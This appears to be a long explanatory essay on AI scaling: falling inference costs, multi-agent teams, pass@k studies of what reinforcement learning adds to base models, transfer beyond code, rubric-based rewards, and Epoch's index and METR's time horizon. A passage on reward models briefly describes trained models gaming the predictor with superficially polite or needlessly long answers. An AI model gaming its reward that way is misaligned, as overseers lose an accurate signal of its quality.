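Epoch AI also disagrees with Ord about how long thinking will stay expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the first model able to do some difficult job costs $50,000 per use, the same job would cost $500 to $2,000 two years later.

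Several things lower the cost. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a method called distillation, so each token takes less computation. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software also helps. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Newer chips also do more computation per dollar.

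In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million to do as well. But its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall a little over fivefold in a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

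Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT arrived at the same range in 2025, using the prices of running models on benchmarks. They tried to remove the effects of competition between sellers and of cheaper hardware, which left about a threefold yearly improvement from better algorithms. Separating these effects matters for forecasts because a company can cut its profit margin only so far. They also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the price of the best result can rise while the price of a fixed result falls.

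Ord thinks an improvement the size of a GPT generation would take a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If costs fell tenfold a year, they would make up for that increase in three years. At fivefold it would take a little over four years, and at threefold more than six. Even Epoch AI expects the fall might slow down. Models below a certain size probably cannot be capable general agents, and heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

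Whether customers would pay the high price in the meantime depends on what the work is worth. A questioner in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* describes the simplest pessimistic case, in which people earn the same wage for every hour, so a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much and can't justify more than twice the computation. The questioner reasonably finds this implausibly simple. A model that finishes a whole project may save an employer the supervision that a model that finishes only half would still need. In a more recent post, Ord asks whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the working time. If it gains less, its cost relative to a person's rises as tasks get longer, and a human could still be cheaper for very long tasks even though the model is cheaper for short ones.

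### Many agents at once

Inference compute need not go into one long chain of reasoning. A developer can run many copies of a model in parallel, and the simplest way is to have each copy attempt the problem alone. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give 63%. With p = 0.000001, even 10,000 attempts give only 1%. Repetition therefore makes occasional success frequent, but barely helps with problems far beyond the model's ability. Someone must also pick out the correct attempt, which is easy if a program can test it and much harder for a business plan. Ord's comparison mostly left out repeated attempts, so Epoch AI suspects that the returns to inference are even better than he thought.

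Agents can also divide the work and send one another messages. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, earlier reasoning models were bad at this because OpenAI had trained them to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in environments with other agents. In September 2026, it announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A single agent would need about 100 years to do that many hours of work.

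One agent would not necessarily have needed 100 years, because members of a large team duplicate work and wait for one another. Economists describe this with a parameter λ, where N workers together make progress N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, nothing is lost. Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, close to what economists find for people. On that estimate:

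| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Extra total work | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Extra total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

The "extra total work" is the number of agent-hours the team uses for each hour that a lone agent would need. If these values applied to the Navier–Stokes run, which used a different and stronger model, one agent would have needed between one year and a little over six years, and would have used between a sixteenth and a hundredth of the computation. Using a team makes sense when an answer this week is worth much more than an answer in several years.

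*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that current teams of agents mostly add speed, rather than the ability to do things that one agent never could. Naam ranks kinds of scaling by how quickly the returns diminish. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns, like those of the log-linear law for RL, diminish faster still. The worst case is a curve on which each tenfold increase in input adds less than the one before. Naam reads the clearest experimental results for large teams on hard problems as following a logarithmic curve or something worse.

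Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, as described by Understanding AI, support him. Going from one agent to ten improved results the most, and adding more helped much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents clearly beat teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. OpenAI's Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI, said of the Navier–Stokes result, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," and added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI has not tried this because such runs are so expensive.

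In September, by contrast, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources. On one task, only the team ever finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where an agent can check its progress along the way, which include much of programming. Understanding AI considers it unclear whether these results hold beyond a few examples.

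The limit on how much text a model can handle at once may explain part of the advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of a million tokens. When a single agent's reasoning grows past that, the software has to summarize the earlier part, which loses details. Ord guesses that the returns to longer thinking get somewhat worse beyond this point, where most published curves stop, so larger teams might become competitive. But if ten agents each write 900,000 tokens, none can read everything the others wrote, so teams must exchange summaries too.

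Naam admits that there are few experiments to go on, and his extrapolation runs to a billion agents. His benchmark curve could also flatten despite steady progress on harder work, because the last problems on a test are often far harder than the first. The more modest, immediate result for the argument from code is that a developer can get work done faster with a team of agents, but each further gain in speed costs more. The first ten agents seem to be much better value than the next ninety.

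### How Ord's forecast has fared

Ord's arithmetic about training costs still holds, since it follows from RL having grown to the size of pretraining. Outsiders cannot check his forecast that RL would bring only one or two more jumps before it became too expensive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have not published how much RL went into their 2026 models.

His broader conclusion has held up less well. In October 2025 he wrote that pretraining had stalled, that RL was close to its effective limit, and that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence", which he changed in November to "may be losing". OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses then fell faster in 2026 than before. Much of OpenAI's improvement probably came from better data and methods, so it doesn't refute a claim about compute alone, but longer thinking was clearly not the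 only remaining source of progress. Brown's explanation of the Navier–Stokes result, that OpenAI had trained a very powerful model, also suggests this.

Not every improvement has required longer answers, either. In its July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed earlier leading models "with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost", though the company is describing its own product. Ord's rule also predicts that a model with more RL will need fewer tokens to match its predecessor, as o3 did. But getting better results with fewer tokens is a larger improvement than his rule predicts from one tenfold increase in RL, unless the token savings were small.

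His emphasis on inference looks better on the hardest problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 problems from a list of 500 leading open problems in mathematics, along with many others. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, the model used an average of three hours of computation per question at the level of OpenAI's Pro service, its most compute-intensive offering. That is a lot of computation for an everyday question, but very little for an open problem that mathematicians have worked on for years.

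## What RL adds to a base model, and whether it carries beyond code

When a program can check the results, a developer can already use a base model's occasional successes by running it many times. If RL only makes those successes more frequent, it saves inference compute but makes no new problems solvable. RL adds something that repeated runs can't if it also lets the model solve problems that the base model would practically never solve. The fourth premise of the argument from code also requires that the gains extend to work other than programming.

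### Why one attempt and a thousand can rank models differently

Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate p is ahead at every k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p. Across a whole set of problems, the order can reverse. In this invented example, half of the problems are easy and half are hard:

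| | p on easy problems | p on hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.02 | 21% | 59% | 100% |
| After RL | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

RL more than doubles the base model's score on one attempt because the trained model solves the easy problems reliably. With a thousand attempts, both models solve every easy problem, so the difference in their scores comes from the hard ones. The base model nearly always solves those at least once, while the trained model seldom does.

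In practice, researchers make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 1,024 attempts gives a pass@256 of 25% and a pass@1024 of 100%. At the largest k, one lucky success scores the same as a thousand, so small differences there mean little.

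### Base models overtake after many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions, most of which other teams had trained on mathematics. The RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with and then overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

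The pattern was the same for code. One model was trained with RL on 12,000 programming problems, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a mathematics collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others:

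| Steps of RL | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, while pass@256 fell on both. By the end, the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from overtraining on a small set.

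They argue that this happens because RL can only reinforce what the model tries. Almost any long string of tokens is nonsense, so the model finds rewards only by staying close to what it learned in pretraining. An unusual approach usually fails, and the update then makes it even rarer. Making the trained model's choices random enough to match the base model's variety recovered only part of the lost coverage. But a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

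The same results leave RL a lot of room to improve pass@1 even if it never adds a new solution. With each of the six RL algorithms tested, pass@1 on the new problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A method that made the base model's existing solutions fully reliable would close that gap.

A model given many attempts at a problem can get it right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had sound reasoning at least once for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Six problems are too few to settle much, but the code results also suggest that the base model's correct answers weren't all guesses,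 since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

### Training for longer

The RL runs in these comparisons were short, and longer training might find solutions that shorter training misses. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. For code, the reward was the fraction of tests passed, so a partly correct program earned some reward.

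A penalty kept the model close to an older copy of itself, which stopped its attempts from becoming too alike. The penalty eventually blocked useful changes too. When progress stalled or scores dropped, the team replaced the old copy with the current model and continued training, for eight runs in all. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The last figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong format and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles.

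ProRL, a separate 2025 paper on this series of models by Liu and other NVIDIA researchers, argued that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. The researchers held that base models outperform RL-trained models at large k mainly in fields where pretraining had already made them strong. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four members of this team had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want its claim to fail.

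The second ProRL model solved 2,388 questions at least once both before and after RL, and never solved 793 either time. After RL, it gained 48 questions it had not solved before and lost 175 that it had. Chance moves some questions in each direction, since one correct attempt is enough to count, but it can hardly explain such a large imbalance. Models with 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though the numbers were small (one lost 23 and gained 8).

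The results for single puzzles vary a lot:

- **Colouring a graph.** The trained model solved 96% of the hard version's questions on one attempt, compared with 12% before RL. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them.
- **Counting legs.** RL raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.
- **BoxNet.** In this puzzle, the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. The trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

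Prolonged RL therefore made some new problems solvable, as the ProRL paper claimed, but across all the tests it lost more solvable problems than it gained. The starting model had already gained much of the benefit of RL by learning to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so these experiments measure what further RL adds.

### Problems the base model almost never solves

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison on the Qwen3-14B model from their scaling tests and on Gemma-3-12B-IT, to which they gave the same 200 steps of mathematics RL. They made 1,024 attempts at each test question. The table gives the percentage solved before and after RL:

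| Test | Qwen3, 1 attempt | Qwen3, 1,024 attempts | Gemma 3, 1 attempt | Gemma 3, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
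| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage at 1,024 attempts fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons. The changes on AIME are weak evidence, because each year's competition has only 30 questions and changes this small could easily be luck. After RL, Qwen no longer solved two 2024 questions, which the base model had solved three times and once in 1,024 attempts. It also solved two 2025 questions that the base model had not, one of them only once.

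Both models gained a lot of coverage on BoxNet's 100 questions. Before RL, Gemma failed one of them in all 1,024 attempts, so its true success rate was very likely below 0.3%. After RL, it succeeded 749 times. The training had included only mathematics, so Gemma can't have learned the answer by practising the puzzle. To solve this question, the model must deliver three boxes, first moving one of them to a neighbouring square. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the plan from before RL delivers only one box, while the later plan carries out every step.

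RL can also destroy an ability the base model had. After a second copy of Qwen was also trained on coding problems, its pass@1 on CodeContests rose from 19.7% to 31.6%, but it solved only 228 of the 377 questions at least once, compared with 238 for the base model. One question asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers, which could take about five billion comparisons if done pair by pair. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After RL, all 1,024 attempts ran out of time. On another question, about switching on lamps, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the base model never did.

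### A shift among strategies

Cheng and colleagues think that RL mainly changes which strategy a model chooses. They divide an answer into two stages, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In a simplified mathematical version of this process, the probability of choosing a strategy that works for a new problem becomes

π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

where M is the set of strategies that work, S is the set that training favours for similar problems, and π₀ is the base model's probability of choosing from a set. After RL, the model chooses only from S, in the same proportions as before.

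Suppose that for some type of problem the base model searches through all cases 60% of the time, sorts the data 30% of the time and looks for a formula 10% of the time. If training favours only searching and sorting, their probabilities rise to 67% and 33%. The chance of solving a problem that requires a formula then falls from 10% to zero, however many attempts the model makes. If training favoured only formulas, that chance would rise from 10% to 100%. Training can therefore widen or narrow coverage, depending on whether the training problems reward the strategies that the test problems need.

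To look for such shifts, the researchers had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before mathematics RL and 16 times after. One language model grouped the answers by strategy, and a second checked the groups. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

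That figure does not establish that RL added new abilities, because 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy 5% of the time, a sample of 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time. In one example, all 16 of the base model's programs compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's programs used binary search, which finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range. The base model had used binary search on other questions, so here RL changed when the model used it.

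The theory can't show whether RL ever creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies from which the base model already chooses. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the training problems have nothing in common. Its main use is to show that both the gains and the losses can be explained without new strategies.

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so a base model could in principle produce any answer, including those it gives after RL. Developers care more about whether the base model would produce the answer within a practical number of attempts.

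### Why reliability matters more on long tasks

The studies of coverage mostly used problems that a model can finish in one answer, where a thousand attempts take little compute. Work on a real software project may take an agent hundreds of steps. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time has a 0.9^200 chance of completing 200 steps, or about one in 1.4 billion. At 99% per step, the chance is 13%. RL can therefore make a practically impossible task achievable just by making each step more reliable.

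Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the true contrast is smaller. But the calculation fits Lambert's account of Deep Research, in which RL makes short steps reliable and a longer run combines them. It also helps reconcile Yue's results with Epoch AI's observation that newer models complete software tasks that older ones couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. The newer models often also had better pretraining, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

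There is little evidence on coverage for frontier models. Pass@1 and pass@16 rose in parallel during Muse Spark's training, which Meta takes as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish this, because in Cheng's experiments, Qwen after mathematics RL was still ahead of its base model at 16 attempts on both MATH500 and AIME 2024, and fell behind only with more attempts.

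A clearer test would be to give a frontier model's base and finished versions thousands of attempts at the same hard problems and check the attempts with a program. OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o and o1, whose base models have nearly the same pretraining loss. No leading company has published such a comparison. Yue and colleagues leave open whether coverage would expand with much larger RL runs, or with training in which a model acts repeatedly and sees the results. The leading companies have moved towards both.

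### From code and mathematics to other fields

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open models before and after RL. The models had 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and most had been trained on mathematics, code or both. It used 16 tests, including medical, legal and financial ones. On average, accuracy rose by 3.6 points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 1.5 points in the others.

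Individual models differed widely from the averages. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and 39 on mathematics but lost about 25 on general reasoning. DeepCoder, a smaller model trained only on code, gained 4.6 points on code, 7.8 on mathematics and 3.9 on general reasoning. Six of the 14 models did worse even in the fields they were trained in. The developers used different data, algorithms and starting models, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the differences.

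The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single field:

| Training problems | Change in the same field | Change in the other two fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Code | +4.2 points | −1.1 points |
| General reasoning | −3.1 points | +0.5 points |

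All of these changes are statistically significant except the last. Hu and colleagues conclude from both parts of their study that gains transfer between mathematics and code, where solutions follow definite logical steps, but not from either to law, finance or medicine, which require broad knowledge and judgement. Training on general reasoning problems did not help with other general reasoning. Each result comes from one training run on a very small model, so the exact sizes of the changes are not very reliable.

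The tests by Cheng and colleagues give a less uniform picture. After mathematics RL, Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma on only four, though both had trained on the same problems. The second copy of Qwen comes closest to isolating the effect of code:

| Test | Qwen3 base | After mathematics RL | After mathematics and code RL | Gemma 3 before RL | After mathematics RL |
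|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Adding 5,000 coding problems further improved Qwen's planning and science scores, but made the model slightly worse at calling tools and following instructions. If the result holds up, training on code improves some other kinds of reasoning but not every skill.

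The huge gain on CoQA probably comes from learning to answer and stop, which RL on any subject can teach, rather than from better understanding. Qwen3-14B-Base had no training as an assistant, and a model that keeps writing after it has answered scores badly on such a test. The same effect may also explain part of the disagreement with Hu's controlled experiment, which started from a model that had already learned to reason and present its answers.

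Some losses have equally mundane causes. One ToolUse task was to get five facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct request to the fact-finding tool. After mathematics RL, the model made the same request, but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the request several times, so the test marked it wrong. Other losses look more serious. The base model rejected a claim that *First for Women* was older than *Arthur's Magazine*, which the text it was given dated to the 1840s, but the trained model accepted the claim.

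In 2025, Maggie Huan and her collaborators, whose mathematics problems Cheng reused, compared RL with fine-tuning on written solutions. According to Cheng and colleagues, that study found that RL carried over to other fields more broadly and caused less forgetting. Cheng's group also found less forgetting with RL in its own experiments. Fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model cut Qwen's instruction-following score from 66.2% to 22.0% and made Gemma worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. However, Qwen scored higher in science after fine-tuning (56.1%) than after RL.

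The leading companies train models on many fields together, and they can add practice in following instructions or refusing harmful requests when those abilities slip. The losses of ability in these experiments therefore poorly predict what will happen in finished products. The experiments are better evidence against assuming that a model which improves at code will also improve at legal or medical work without training for it. Developers who want those improvements need to train the model with rewards from legal or medical tasks.

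### Work that no program can check

Even in science, many problems have no answer that a program can easily check. Liu, Diao and colleagues began with 274,000 science problems that other researchers had extracted automatically from existing documents. They removed those without a usable reference answer, then asked GPT-4o whether DeepSeek-R1's solution matched the reference, and kept only the problems where it did. About 25,000 (9%) remained. The filter removed faulty problems, but it also removed sound ones that R1 could not solve, and a stronger model might have learned the most from those.

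An essay, a legal memo or a business plan can't be checked against a single correct answer. Before RL with verifiable rewards became common, developers trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The weakness is that the model being trained learns to produce answers the predictor scores highly. Liu, Diao and colleagues give the examples of answers that are superficially polite or needlessly long.

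A rubric makes the judgement more specific. An expert lists the requirements for each task, and a language model judges whether each one is met. For a legal memo, the rubric might give three points for citing the right statute, two for stating the correct deadline and one for noting what is uncertain. A memo that meets only the first two requirements earns a reward of 5/6, or 0.83. Partial credit also lets the model being trained learn from attempts that would all fail a strict test.

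However, the judge makes mistakes, and these matter most when good answers are rare. The AI judge that Alibaba built to find faulty coding environments was 79% accurate. Suppose a judge is that accurate on both good and bad answers. If 5% of a model's answers are good, the judge passes 79% of the good ones and 21% of the bad ones, so only about one in six of the answers it passes is good. If half of the model's answers are good, 79% of those it passes are good.

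A good answer is still almost four times as likely to earn the reward as a bad one. As with a critic, more attempts average out a judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. If a judge always scores confident answers higher, RL will make the model more confident whether or not it is right. A rubric has a similar limit, since it gives no reward for anything its author forgot to list.

Lambert noted in his 2025 Interconnects post that this problem also affects programming, where several solutions may pass the tests and people then choose between them by taste. He also thought the quality of Deep Research's reports was closer to a matter of human preference than to something a program can verify. He saw a clearer path for RL in returning to human preferences than in moving to ever longer tasks with rare, checkable results. A computer can run millions of tests in a day, while experts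 take much longer to write rubrics and compare answers. On this path, how far a company can scale RL would depend on its supply of chips, how much expert time it can buy, and how well AI judges can stand in for the experts.

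## Two measures of overall progress: Epoch's index and METR's time horizon

Most public studies of RL use small open models. To judge whether the best models have kept improving, researchers rely mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, which cover several years. Both began to rise faster during 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

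A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because new models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

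Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 would score 12%, and models at 140, 150 and 160 would score 50%, 88% and 98%. Going from 150 to 160 adds only ten percentage points to the score, so Epoch AI needs harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two, so a score of 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits its statistical model. An earlier edition had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2, while the September 2026 edition has it slightly behind.

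### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of task a model can complete, in the working time of a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the original 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 small steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest set had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

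P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.4, so the model would succeed on roughly 40% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 60% of tasks half as long. On a curve this flat, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 60% doubles the 50% horizon. Small errors in the measured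 success rate therefore cause large errors in the horizon, and the upper limit of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to the premise that difficulty can be measured by human working time, and ability by the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. One of the tasks, writing software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. Another job that takes as long might need far less attention to special cases, or far more unwritten knowledge. The horizon is easier to defend as a way to compare models on one set of tasks than as a forecast of which jobs they can do.

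### The two series

GPT-4 scored 126 on the ECI in March 2023, o1 scored 143 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that September. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the reasoning models that set a record on release and another to earlier record-holders without reasoning training. Record scores rose by 14 points a year among the reasoning models and by 6 among the others. The reasoning line, fitted to models up to June 2026, predicted 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra came out, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra scored slightly higher than predicted. If the trend continues, a model that sets a record in early December 2026 should score about 169, with an interval from 165 to 175.

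METR's 50% horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, six and a half hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version with more long tasks. Before the revision, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth under the new version at about tenfold a year. Some of the difference comes from the revision itself, which raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, from 2 hours 53 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes.

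The series effectively ends with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. METR put its horizon at "at least 16 hours" and considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Its collection had 19 software tasks that it expected to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Notes*, a list of the group's smaller studies, had no newer estimate as of mid-November 2026. The lack of a higher number since April reflects a limit of the test, so it can't be used to judge whether models stopped improving.

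### What changed in 2024

In an analysis of scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI began improving 90% faster in April 2024. It found that METR's time horizon began improving 40% faster in October 2024. April is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which might seem to rule them out as the cause of the ECI's acceleration.

The early date could come from the fitting method. If scores jump and then rise faster, a line with a single bend cannot reproduce the jump, so the best fit bends too early. Epoch AI's two later lines show both the jump and the faster rise. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line was already nearly 5 points above the other. The two lines meet in February 2024 if extended backwards, before any reasoning model existed. An estimated break in April is therefore compatible with a real change in September.

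Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and compared their predictions with later results. For the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the most accurate predictions came from giving reasoning models a separate line. On these measures, reasoning models brought both an immediate jump and progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data do not establish exactly how growth changed.

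OpenAI's loss series suggests that larger or better pretraining was not the main cause. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the company's ECI score rose by 27 points, while the loss on its own code changed little. GPT-4o and o1 give a cleaner comparison because their base models have almost the same loss, yet GPT-4o scored 129 and o1 scored 143.

DeepSeek's models allow a similar check, because the company developed R1 from the same base model as V3. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, and their 90% intervals do not overlap.

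These gains partly reflect longer thinking, since R1 and o1 write many more tokens before they answer. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers more directly scored 139.0. Their training also differed, so even comparing these two versions does not separate the effect of RL from that of inference compute.

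Better training data is another possible cause, and it might have improved scores on code and mathematics without lowering OpenAI's loss much. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and training models to write out their reasoning arrived within a few months of each other. Timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate the acceleration. All three measures that showed it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and companies have done the most RL. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Companies have probably trained less for that setting. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

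METR has compared time horizons across nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the rates of improvement were broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling. So progress extends beyond software, though these tests still have definite answers. Neither measure shows how much faster models have improved at work whose quality people have to judge.

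### Two companies, two dates

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different dates. Epoch AI's scores for the two companies' models broadly agree:

| Company | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 23 |
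| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 13 |
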